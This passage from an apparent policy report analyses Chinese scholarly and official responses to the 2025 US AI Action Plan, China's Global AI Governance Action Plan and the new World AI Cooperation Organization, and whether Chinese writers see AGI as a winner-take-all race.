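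Supporters of strict controls worry less about lost sales than about advanced chips, which could strengthen the Chinese armed forces and help Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic takes this position, according to Cai. Just Security found little guidance in Trump's AI action plan on how to weigh Nvidia's market share against denying China millions of chips. The American economist Martin Chorzempa thought the plan favoured spreading American technology even if some capabilities reached China, as reported in WorldECR's *Trump's AI action plan signals shift 'from guardrails to greenlights'* (2025).

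Lu and Cai argued that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips would put pressure on Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, while the US government took about 15 per cent of the revenue and gained new ways to track the chips. If they are right, a ban costs Nvidia money but protects Huawei from its strongest competitor. China's AI companies and its chipmakers therefore have different interests in the controls. Zhou left out this difference when appealing to the companies of both countries.

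### Scholars looked for causes in Washington

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, wrote the calmest Chinese analysis of the plan. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), an English article from September, described deregulation, data centres, domestic chip production, adoption by industry and military use. Xiao did not call the plan zero-sum, accuse Washington of hegemony or recommend a Chinese response.

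Xiao mentioned two military proposals, a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and agreements that would give the Pentagon access to commercial computing power in a major conflict. Xiao presented both as further parts of an American effort to stay ahead, while China Daily did not mention either.

Xiao explained the plan mainly through American politics, as a reflection of the ideas of the "tech right", a group of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who want few rules and oppose what they call woke culture. Xiao pointed to the investor David Sacks, who played a central part in drafting the plan, and to the influence of Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and others. If this is correct, much of the plan would probably exist even without a Chinese rival, because its drafters wanted deregulation anyway.

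The evidence for this is good but circumstantial. Sacks's role shows that the group had direct access, and the plan's content matches its beliefs. But Xiao did not trace particular measures to particular investors, and made some factual mistakes. For example, Xiao described Stargate as "a large-scale national initiative" that had immediately secured $500 billion, when its backers had announced only $100 billion for immediate use. This description shows some of the same confusion between private and public plans as the earlier Chinese Academy of Sciences study.

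Other Chinese researchers also wrote about these investors. Han Liqun of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued on 1 August that technology and capital were moving from lobbying Washington to reshaping it, according to a summary on the website China-US Focus. Lu and Cai attributed the new policy to the tech right, pressure from China's cheaper, open models, and uncertainty about whether huge investments in AI would pay off, which made the administration reluctant to burden companies with rules.

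Lu and Cai also found a weakness in the plan that the newspapers had missed. In their view, American policy tries to serve the market, economic nationalism and national security at once, but the market needs openness, nationalism needs protection and security needs control. They thought its success would depend on the administration balancing the three. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary similarly criticized "competing impulses" in the plan's international strategy.

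Their article, written in Chinese, is harsher than Xiao's. They accused Washington of wanting "unipolar hegemony" and of moving from staying ahead of China to making the gap permanent. They submitted the first version on 8 July, two weeks before the plan appeared, so their overall judgement probably did not depend on the plan. They were also careless with some of their evidence. They attributed a tightening of the "Buy American" purchasing rules to the Trump administration, but it happened in February 2024, almost a year before Trump returned to office.

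Zhang Monan of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a Beijing think tank, likewise criticised American policy before the plan came out, arguing in an article of 9 July that Washington had made China "a presumptive problem" by treating flows of AI data as a security risk. The article is evidence of what Chinese specialists already thought, not a response to the goal of dominance that the White House announced two weeks later.

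Chinese experts could also describe the plan without criticism when they wrote with Americans. A consensus document from a dialogue on the digital economy, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) in October, recorded that the plan "called for U.S. technological dominance" and listed it alongside higher tariffs and new restrictions on Chinese companies. Both sides had to agree on the text, so its neutral wording may be milder than the Chinese participants' own views.

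#### Fudan's comparison of Trump's two terms

Lu and Cai saw Trump's second term largely as a selective continuation of his first. He kept the policies that helped the United States compete and removed those that regulated companies. Cai and Wang saw a deeper change. They wrote that the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all treated AI as a tool for American development, though they differed over how much to regulate it. Trump's 2019 order on AI, for instance, focused on research, technical standards and skills.

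They argue that in Trump's second term, AI became part of American power itself and a way for him to display his personal authority. They cite his cancellation of Biden's policies, his preference for loyal officials and his efforts to stop individual states from making their own AI rules. In their view, full-stack AI exports extend that power abroad by making other countries rely on American systems.

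Cai and Wang expect Trump to deregulate AI companies that add to his power and restrict those that do not. Their theory explains why the administration freed most AI companies from regulation but punished Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But because the theory allows for both deregulation and restriction, it could explain almost any decision. Cai and Wang would need to show a case in which Trump gave up power over AI for some other reason, or explain why none exists.

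In an August 2026 interview, Cai compared the three administrations more simply. Trump's first administration tried to keep American technology from particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. Biden's controlled the equipment, chips and software that China needed to build the most capable AI. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI. This comparison depends less on Trump's motives and is easier to check against the policies.

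Cai and Wang also disagree with Li and Li about how the United States chooses its partners. Li and Li wrote that American officials rally allies by contrasting democratic with authoritarian AI. Cai and Wang found that Trump had largely dropped this distinction and would work with any country that used American technology and followed American export rules, including the United Arab Emirates. If so, the blocs that Chinese newspapers feared would depend more on whose technology countries buy than on their political systems.

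### What did Chinese writers find useful in the plan?

Open praise was rare. Xiao came closest, reporting without objection the administration's view that large, established American organisations had been too slow to adopt AI. Xiao described the proposed remedies in some detail, including a "try first" culture and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under looser rules. These measures resemble China's own emphasis on applying AI, though Xiao did not make the comparison.

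Zhang Xi ignored this part of the plan. The China Daily article quoted an American researcher, Scott Singer, as saying that "the application layer has been totally ignored" in the United States. That may have been a fair description of American practice until then, but the White House had just published a list of measures to change it.

Li and Li, like Lu and Cai, contrasted a closed American approach with an open Chinese one, but none of them told readers that the White House plan now called for leading American open models. Chatham House had called this the surprising part of the plan and interpreted it as a challenge to China's lead. Reporting it accurately would have weakened the contrast, although it would also have let Chinese writers claim that Washington was copying China. Cai and Wang did quote the passage on open models, as evidence that Washington wanted to make American standards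 global.

By 2026 Cai Cuihong was willing to say of American and Chinese AI development, in the Guancha.cn interview, that "the two paths are in fact converging". Cai said the United States was catching up in data centres, electricity grids and industrial uses, while China was strengthening its frontier models, basic research and chips. Cai therefore rejected the idea that Americans care only about technology and Chinese only about applications. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* had reached a similar conclusion about the two governments' plans of July 2025.

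## Was China's Global AI Governance Action Plan a reply to Washington?

Chinese officials had probably prepared most of the Global AI Governance Action Plan before they saw the US AI Action Plan, but Chinese writers soon used the Chinese plan as a reply to Washington. China released its plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American one, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference that day and proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The timing made the two plans look connected, and one of Li's warnings seemed to be about the United States. But the conference takes place every year, and the Chinese plan builds on proposals from 2023 and names no country.

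### What Li Qiang said in Shanghai

Xinhua's official English account of Li's speech, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), is mild. In it, Li urged countries to agree soon on a global framework and rules for AI, which he said must remain "a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans". He offered to share China's "AI development experience and technological products", especially with the Global South, and promised joint research and more sharing of open-source technology.

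Foreign reporters highlighted Li's sharper remarks. Sobhan's report for the German broadcaster DW, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025), said Li had warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025) put the same warning in its headline but noted that Li did not name any countries.

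Xinhua's short English summary contains neither "exclusive game" nor "monopoly". Li very probably did give the warning, since more than one news agency reported it. But if officials had meant it as China's answer to Washington, they would hardly have left it out of the version for foreign readers.

On 29 July, the day after the conference closed, Shenzhen TV asked the Foreign Ministry to sum up the results. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun reduced Li's speech to three suggestions: fairer access to AI, more cooperation on research and talent, and common rules (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*, 2025). He said that the Global AI Governance Action Plan drew on other countries' experience and provided "China's wisdom and contribution". He also said that the new organisation would "echo the aspiration of the Global South"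 and help to close the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not.

Guo did not mention the US AI Action Plan, and no reporter asked him whether the Chinese plan was a response to it. The trade talks in Sweden were now under way, so he had the same reason for restraint as on 24 July.

### Was the timing deliberate?

Outside analysts disagreed about whether the timing was a coincidence. Graham Brookie, who runs the Atlantic Council's technology programmes, wrote that the closeness of the two announcements "is no coincidence", but gave no evidence. In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, Stanford University researcher Mok (2025) wrote that the timing "may be coincidental".

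The dates support Mok's view. Li also opened the previous conference, on 4 July 2024, and called for international cooperation on AI there too, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions came to the 2025 event, including ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries. The organisers must have invited most of them well before 23 July.

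Li's attendance needs no special explanation, since he had given the opening speech a year earlier, though the timing of the announcement looks suspicious. In *Li Qiang to Attend the 2025 World AI Conference* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that he would attend at 15:08 on 24 July, less than a day after the White House released its plan.

The ideas were also older than the American plan. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, with its 11 proposals, dates from October 2023. Two days after Li's speech, China Daily presented the proposed organisation as a continuation of that initiative.

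Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), working mostly at Tsinghua University, tried to measure the connection in their paper *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They scored fifteen international AI bodies and documents for their emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus their emphasis on rights and safety. The proposed WAICO scored +2.0 and Xi's 2023 initiative +1.5, while the European Union's AI Act scored −2.0. The researchers concluded that only the two Chinese projects combined this orientation with membership open to every state.

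They overstate the gap a little, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scored +1.0. They also scored the organisation using China's own founding statements, so its closeness to an earlier Chinese text is not very surprising. Still, their result fits a policy China had been developing for some time.

None of this rules out a reply. Trump's January order had announced that an American plan was coming, so Chinese officials had six months to prepare a contrast. The three days between the two plans were too short to draft an international plan and bring in ministers to hear it, but long enough to add a sentence to a speech. Li's "exclusive game" warning is therefore more likely to have been a direct reply than the plan itself.

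The Chinese plan could also be a response to American policy in general. Guey and colleagues describe the proposed organisation as a case of "competitive regime creation", the political science term for when states unhappy with existing institutions build new ones. Many existing Western-led AI bodies admit only countries that share certain political values, so China had reason to want an alternative even if the White House had not published a plan that week.

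### Six principles and thirteen actions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) begins with six principles. AI should serve humanity, respect national sovereignty, support development, stay safe and under control, treat countries fairly, and grow through open cooperation. Thirteen actions follow, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Using AI (actions 1, 2, 3 and 9).** Governments and companies should spread AI through industry, farming, health care, education and public services. Countries should also "reduce and remove technology barriers".
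- **Building the foundations (actions 4 to 7).** These cover data centres and networks, open-source software, shared data, and the energy and water that AI consumes.
- **Setting rules (actions 8 and 10).** International bodies should develop technical standards. Countries should test AI systems for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies.
- **Working together (actions 11 to 13).** The United Nations should lead, countries that are ahead in AI should help developing ones, and companies and researchers from different countries should keep talking.

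The plan has no budget, deadlines or enforcement, and assigns no task to a particular government. Its authorship is also unclear, since the text begins its proposals with "we hereby put forward" but lists no signatories. Liang, the Tsinghua professor who discussed the plan in an August column in Xinhua, called it a joint release by China and its international partners, while Guo presented it as a Chinese contribution.

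The plan was clearly meant for readers abroad. The ministry published the full English text on its website at 23:55 on the day of the conference, although Mok wrote that the plan existed only in Chinese.

### Four provisions beside the American plan

The two plans cover several of the same subjects, and on some of them China's position is nearly the opposite of the American one.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Action Plan | US AI Action Plan |
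|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | Faster construction worldwide, with support for the Global South | Data centres and chip factories in America, and complete American systems for allies |
| Open source | Open-source communities across borders | Leading open models made in America |
| Standards | Dialogue among national bodies and a role for international ones | American influence in international bodies, partly to counter China |
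| Global governance | The United Nations as the "main channel" | No leading role for the United Nations |

The Chinese and American offers to poorer countries differ most on infrastructure. Under action 4 of the Chinese plan, these countries would get help to develop AI "in line with their national conditions". Action 12 encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure and laboratories with them. Unlike the White House, China did not ask them to join an alliance. But the plan doesn't specify who would pay or whose chips the data centres would use. It also proposes a "unified computing power standard system", which could favour Chinese equipment if Chinese companies did most of the work on the standard.

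The two governments are closer on **open source** than their language suggests, since both want developers around the world to use open models. The Chinese plan calls for an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". Washington restricts advanced chips because it considers them sensitive, so American officials could accept that wording without giving up any export controls. The line about technology barriers in action 2 is closer to a criticism of those controls, though it doesn't mention them.

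The disagreement over standards is partly about how much influence each country should have in the same institutions. China's plan names three technical standards bodies: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is a UN agency, the International Organization for Standardization, and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American plan criticizes "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'" from international bodies, but recommends working inside them to promote American values and resist "authoritarian influence", as Mok pointed out.

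Mok added that the ITU had already published more than 150 AI-related standards, according to its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had endorsed Bogdan-Martin, an American, for a second term, a year earlier than usual, which suggests the Trump administration did not intend to leave the agency to China.

The clearest contrast is over the United Nations. Action 11 supports a new international scientific panel on AI and a new regular dialogue between governments, both under the UN. It also ties the plan to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. But UN members had already made the commitments that action 11 implements, so it is weak evidence that China wrote the plan in July 2025 as a reply to Washington.

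The two governments also differ on energy. The Chinese plan proposes international standards for AI's use of electricity and water, while the White House wants to remove environmental rules that slow construction. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* noted that critics regard "sustainable" AI as a paradox when countries are trying to expand so quickly. The criticism applies to the Chinese plan too, because action 4 calls for faster construction of data centres.

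### Whose influence does the plan serve?

Several Western analysts thought China's plan would extend Chinese influence, much as the American plan was meant to do for the United States. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, described it as part of a years-long effort to dominate AI governance. According to Thibaut, Beijing builds coalitions of developing countries that vote with it at the United Nations, and also promotes Chinese technology to them. Huawei, for example, sells governments a complete system called "AI in a Box", and such deals often come with financial incentives and training in Chinese approaches to regulation.

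If Thibaut is right, the White House was copying a Chinese practice when it decided to export complete AI systems. That would also weaken Brookie's suggestion, in the same publication, that the timing was deliberate, because China would not have needed an American plan to prompt a strategy it had been pursuing for years.

Li's speech gives the argument some support. He offered to share Chinese "technological products" along with experience, but did not say whether China would give them away or sell them. The plan itself contains no call to buy Chinese technology.

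Mok called the plan a "charm offensive" for readers abroad. In his view, China was just as interested in AI leadership and national security, but had put those aims in other documents. The American plan combines industrial policy, security and diplomacy, while the Chinese one covers only international cooperation. A reader who compared them without looking at Chinese domestic policy, such as the AI Plus programme that followed in August, would underestimate how competitive China is.

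Mok and Brookie also expected Beijing to use the plan to give states more control over AI. Mok thought that companies and civil groups would have little or no say in the system China wanted. The plan's text is more mixed. It makes respect for national sovereignty a principle and calls for a "multilateral" system, which usually means one run by governments. But it also invites companies, research institutes and individual citizens to take part, and emphasises industry's role in writing standards. China's conduct in the ITU and the new organisation will be better evidence of its intentions than the plan's wording.

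Some developing countries may want what China is offering. Iria Puyosa, also of the Atlantic Council, noted that the plan's emphasis on sovereignty and development matches positions that China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, have long taken together at the United Nations. Puyosa thought these countries might see the American plan as confrontational and hesitate to depend more on US technology. Digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America are more wary of China because they fear Chinese-style data rules would help their own governments watch and repress citizens.

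Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quoted an unnamed analyst who saw "two camps" forming. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council found more common ground, since both governments want widely accessible AI, better training data, and more energy infrastructure. He thought this might allow them to agree on some non-political standards, as they did when they signed the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration on AI safety.

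Among Chinese sources, Liang's column most directly used the plan as an answer to Washington. Liang placed the Chinese plan "in stark contrast" to the American one and singled out the American plan's provisions on rivals: stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, opposing certain countries in international bodies, and pressing allies to adopt US export controls. Liang wrote, "The geopolitical undertones are unmistakable."

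Liang judged the Chinese plan partly by its wording, counting 20 uses of "global", 16 of "international" and 29 of words for sharing and joint effort. These counts show how the drafters wanted the plan to sound, but they are little evidence of what China will do. Liang did not discuss whether Chinese exports or a headquarters in Shanghai would increase China's influence, so the column does not really answer the Western criticism. Liang also traced the plan to Xi's 2023 initiative, which supports the view that Beijing was continuing its own policy and found the American plan a convenient contrast.

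### From proposal to organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization was the most concrete proposal of July 2025, and Xi presented it to other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. In June 2026, it still had little beyond a name, a host city and a purpose. Guey and colleagues scored it one out of five based on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

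On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the Asian members. Neither the United States nor any European Union member signed. The membership still extends beyond China's closest partners, since Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies with independent foreign policies.

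CCTV's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

Xi announced the organisation's creation at the 2026 World AI Conference on 17 July. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that the organisation was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Guterres was a guest at the launch, but his account of the organisation's origins agrees with China's.

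George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who attended the conference, told Ng and Chan that he instead saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Washington launched Pax Silica in late 2025, several months after Li proposed the organisation, so Pax Silica cannot explain the original proposal, though it may have given Beijing a reason to move faster.

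The organisation is meant for cooperation and has no apparent power to regulate. CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), carried by the business news site Yicai, reported that the organisation's priority is helping developing countries use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It is also supposed to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the United Nations. CCTV added that membership would not stop countries from working with others or place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. These terms should make the organisation easy to join, but they leave it with little means of controlling dangerous AI.

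The organisation's functions also include technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. If members adopted common standards, the organisation could matter commercially even without the power to regulate.

The new body's relationship with the United Nations remains unclear. A Chinese journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about it in *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年7月17日)* (2026). Lin replied that China wants AI governance to proceed under the UN framework and listed UN agreements that it supports. He did not explain how the new body would divide the work with the UN's own dialogue and scientific panel.

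At the same briefing, Lin repeated Xi's promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres run with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are China's commitments, not the organisation's projects.

On 6 November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, through a decision of the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026). *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, praised the government for acting within four months and complained that developing countries had too little say in AI governance. On 9 November, Guo Jiakun was still talking about getting the organisation into operation, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). No budget, director or completed project has come to light.

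## Did Chinese respondents accept that AGI is a race with a winner?

Most Chinese respondents accepted that countries compete over AI, and China's leaders want to come out ahead. Very few accepted that the competition is about AGI, or that it ends once somebody has built it. Chinese policy prioritizes spreading AI through the economy over reaching AGI first, which a shortage of advanced chips may partly explain. However, at least one leading Chinese company does want to build AGI.

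### The American argument, step by step

The American argument for a race is roughly that AGI may arrive soon, that the first country to have it will gain a lead others cannot close, and that the US government must therefore make sure the United States gets there first.

Son had made the first step of the argument at the Stargate launch, and the commission made the other two. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", and that he would rather see AGI in American hands than in those of the Chinese government. The White House left AGI out of the US AI Action Plan but still presented AI as a race with a winner. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, described the resulting view of AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

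Few Chinese respondents discussed when AGI might arrive. The CCID analyst in Global Times gave no date, and neither did Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang in their study of Stargate. But Lu Chuanying of Tongji University discussed it in his chapter of the Tsinghua collection, also published in English as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He wrote that nobody can predict when AGI will come or which technical route will lead to it, and that it remains quite uncertain whether anyone will build it at all.

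Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found similar doubts closer to the government. They reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. AI has improved a great deal since then, so some may have changed their minds.

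Chinese writers disagree on the second step, that the lead would last. Lu calls AGI a strategic asset that could alter "even international power configuration", but he does not argue that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. Li Yan, writing about AI in general, had rejected the idea of a lasting monopoly, arguing that no country can keep a technology to itself. Li and Yang, who believed that Washington had a state AGI programme and so had the most reason to worry, did not discuss whether a lead would last.

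Some Americans doubt this step too. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked what would happen in the six months or so between an American AGI and a Chinese one that would leave the winner in a wholly different position. A believer in the race would answer that a system able to improve itself could make a six-month lead permanent. None of the Chinese respondents addressed this claim, which is central to the American argument.

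An indirect report suggests that some people in China don't think being first matters much. The physicist Steve Hsu met Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. According to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment appears in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Hsu had the impression of a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and make most of the money. This is weak evidence because it is one American's summary of another's impressions, but it is the most direct Chinese rejection on record of the idea that whoever gets there first would keep a lasting lead.

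Chinese views of the third step depend on what the state would be racing for. The CCID analyst and the Academy researchers asked for a concentrated state effort but not for a Chinese AGI target. Lu also gives the state a large role, for reasons that have little to do with rivalry with the United States. He argues that companies left to themselves may all choose the same technical route, and that markets handle the social risks badly. He thinks the state should support long exploration and keep the risks under control, but not pick the technology.

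Two other contributors to the volume worried more about how racing affects safety. Xiao Qian conceded that "no major power wants to fall behind", but warned that if governments treat every AI advance as zero-sum, cooperating on safety will be politically hard just when they most need to do it. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, suggested that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

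An August article in China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, accepted that AI is a race but argued that global competition had moved from the technical performance of models to whole industrial ecosystems. It said China needed to apply AI more widely to win the initiative. A country can lead or fall behind in such a contest without ever reaching a point at which it has won.

### Lu Chuanying's two paths

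Lu gives the fullest Chinese account of how the United States and China approach AGI. The American "model-centric path" relies on a few large companies and has AGI as its ultimate goal. Lu thinks this path gives the United States global influence but risks a technical dead end. He also thinks that concentrating so much computing power and data in a few companies risks making ethical and security problems worse.

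Lu calls the Chinese approach a "general-purpose infrastructure path". It treats AGI as a basic capability, like a power grid, to be built into the economy and public services, more than as a destination. The state connects computing centres, opens up data and finds uses for AI, while researchers try several technical routes. Lu thinks this approach is more stable and controllable, but he expects the costs of coordination to rise and cannot say when it will produce a breakthrough. He ranks neither country's path above the other and regards both as rational given each country's institutions and stage of development.

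The comparison is even-handed, but Lu makes American policy look more consistent than it was. He dates American preparation for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report and counts the US AI Action Plan as part of it, though the plan never uses the term. He also writes that a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure used Stargate as its cornerstone, but Biden signed that order a week before Trump announced Stargate. Like the Academy study, though to a lesser degree, Lu mistakenly treats a private investment as government policy.

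Lu counts the Global AI Governance Action Plan and a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing as parts of a Chinese path to AGI, yet he also writes that "China's strategic documents do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". If officials never adopted AGI as an aim, that path might be better described as industrial policy that could one day help somebody build it.

### Do Chinese policy documents mention AGI?

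Lu's claim about the documents is wrong if taken literally. On 5 March 2026, three months before Tsinghua published his chapter, the government submitted a draft of its 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030, to the national legislature. The twelfth chapter of the draft (NPC Observer, *15th Five Year Plan Draft*, 2026) includes a call to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the term Lu uses for AGI in the first line of his Chinese original.

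The state news agency Xinhua translated it the same way in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". In *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

China's leaders had used the term earlier, though not in a plan. In April 2023 the Politburo concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" while guarding against risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. Fynn Heide of the research organisation GovAI saw this as a change, noting in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the State Council's 2017 AI plan and the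 documents after it had rarely mentioned general systems.

Local governments used the term much more freely. Beijing Municipality (2023) issued measures to develop what the English text calls the city's "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector". In *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization promised to support research on the basic theory of AGI. Anhui Province used the language closest to Washington's. The stated purpose of its *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023) is to "seize the commanding heights" of AGI. But Anhui's officials mainly wanted to build up local industry, and their rivals were presumably other provinces as much as other countries.

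Lu's claim is easier to defend if the Chinese term means something less than AGI. The term can refer to AI that equals a person, or just to AI that handles many kinds of task. Translators at Georgetown's CSET chose "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" for what appear to be the same Beijing measures, mentioned in their version of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, also prefers "general-purpose" in her contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection on the Five-Year Plan. Luong draws the same distinction in the paper for the US commission, where "general AI" means broadly capable systems for uses such as manufacturing.

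On that reading, no national plan has made a machine with human-level intelligence its goal. But a second phrase in the draft Five-Year Plan is harder to read that way. The plan's section on brain science includes the aim of building "brain-inspired general intelligence systems" (类脑通用智能系统), which sounds more like a long-term research project than software with many uses.

AGI gets only half a sentence in the draft, after AI agents and robots, and the verb is "explore". Costigan pointed out that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI at all. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing over several years without staking the future on it. The planners used their most urgent language for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few similar fields where China depends on foreign suppliers, promising "extraordinary measures"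 and "decisive breakthroughs".

### Winning the race but losing security

Chinese scholars more readily accept that there is a race in military AI. Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University and wrote in the same volume as Lu, called it "a classic zero-sum dynamic". Chinese officials normally use that phrase to criticise American policy, but Qi applied it to both countries. He noted that China has repeatedly said it does not want an AI arms race, but that in practice neither side will risk looking weak. When one deploys a new system, the other feels pressure to match it.

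Qi fears that China and the United States will "win the race but lose security". He considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states that only want to protect themselves frighten each other into arming. Each country also hopes that AI will change the military balance in its favour.

The danger grows with the scale of the decisions. On the battlefield, faster targeting gives commanders less time to stop a clash from spreading. At the nuclear level, better AI surveillance could help the stronger side find the other's missiles. The weaker side might then fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to fire first.

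Unlike the American commissioners, Qi therefore expects no safe position at the end of the race. In the Chinese edition, he proposes a modest remedy, a channel through which the two governments could quickly check whether an AI-related incident is real, how far it has spread and whether somebody has faked it, without arguing then about blame.

Qi wrote about AI in weapons and command systems and did not discuss AGI. His chapter shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can openly describe China as a competitor in an arms race, but it is not evidence that China is trying to build AGI for its armed forces.

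### Is China racing to AGI anyway?

Even if Chinese writers rejected the American premise that AGI is a race with a winner, their government may have been quietly acting on it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg held a similar view in 2024, when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Obsolete, an online publication, searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report's few references to AGI were all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to a request for comment. Obsolete compared his claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist. The article acknowledged that the missing evidence doesn't prove Helberg wrong, but his statement shows only what one commissioner believed.

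Kuiken's argument did not depend on evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. He could have said the same about almost any rival and any technology, so we learn little about China from his advice, though it may be sensible caution.

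#### What the AI Plus policy shows

The best evidence against a race to AGI is Beijing's instructions to its own officials. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus and published on 26 August 2025, covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for more than 70 per cent of the country to be using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

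ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compared this policy with the American one and found that the State Council stressed experiments in industry and society over "abstract visions of 'AGI'". The Chinese text does not mention defence and refers to national security once, compared with 24 times in the US AI Action Plan. The adoption targets have no clear measure, but ChinaTalk expected them to work as signals to ambitious local officials, who would start programmes to show that they were meeting them.

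However, AI Plus is not a cautious policy. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft it, said the drafters had agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". They also called for research on several technical routes, very large computing clusters and more public money, all of which would help someone trying to build AGI.

A published policy also can't rule out a secret programme, and the original Manhattan Project was secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no signs of a major Chinese investment of that kind. A secret programme would probably need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which would be hard to hide while Chinese companies are short of them.

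#### Spending and computing power

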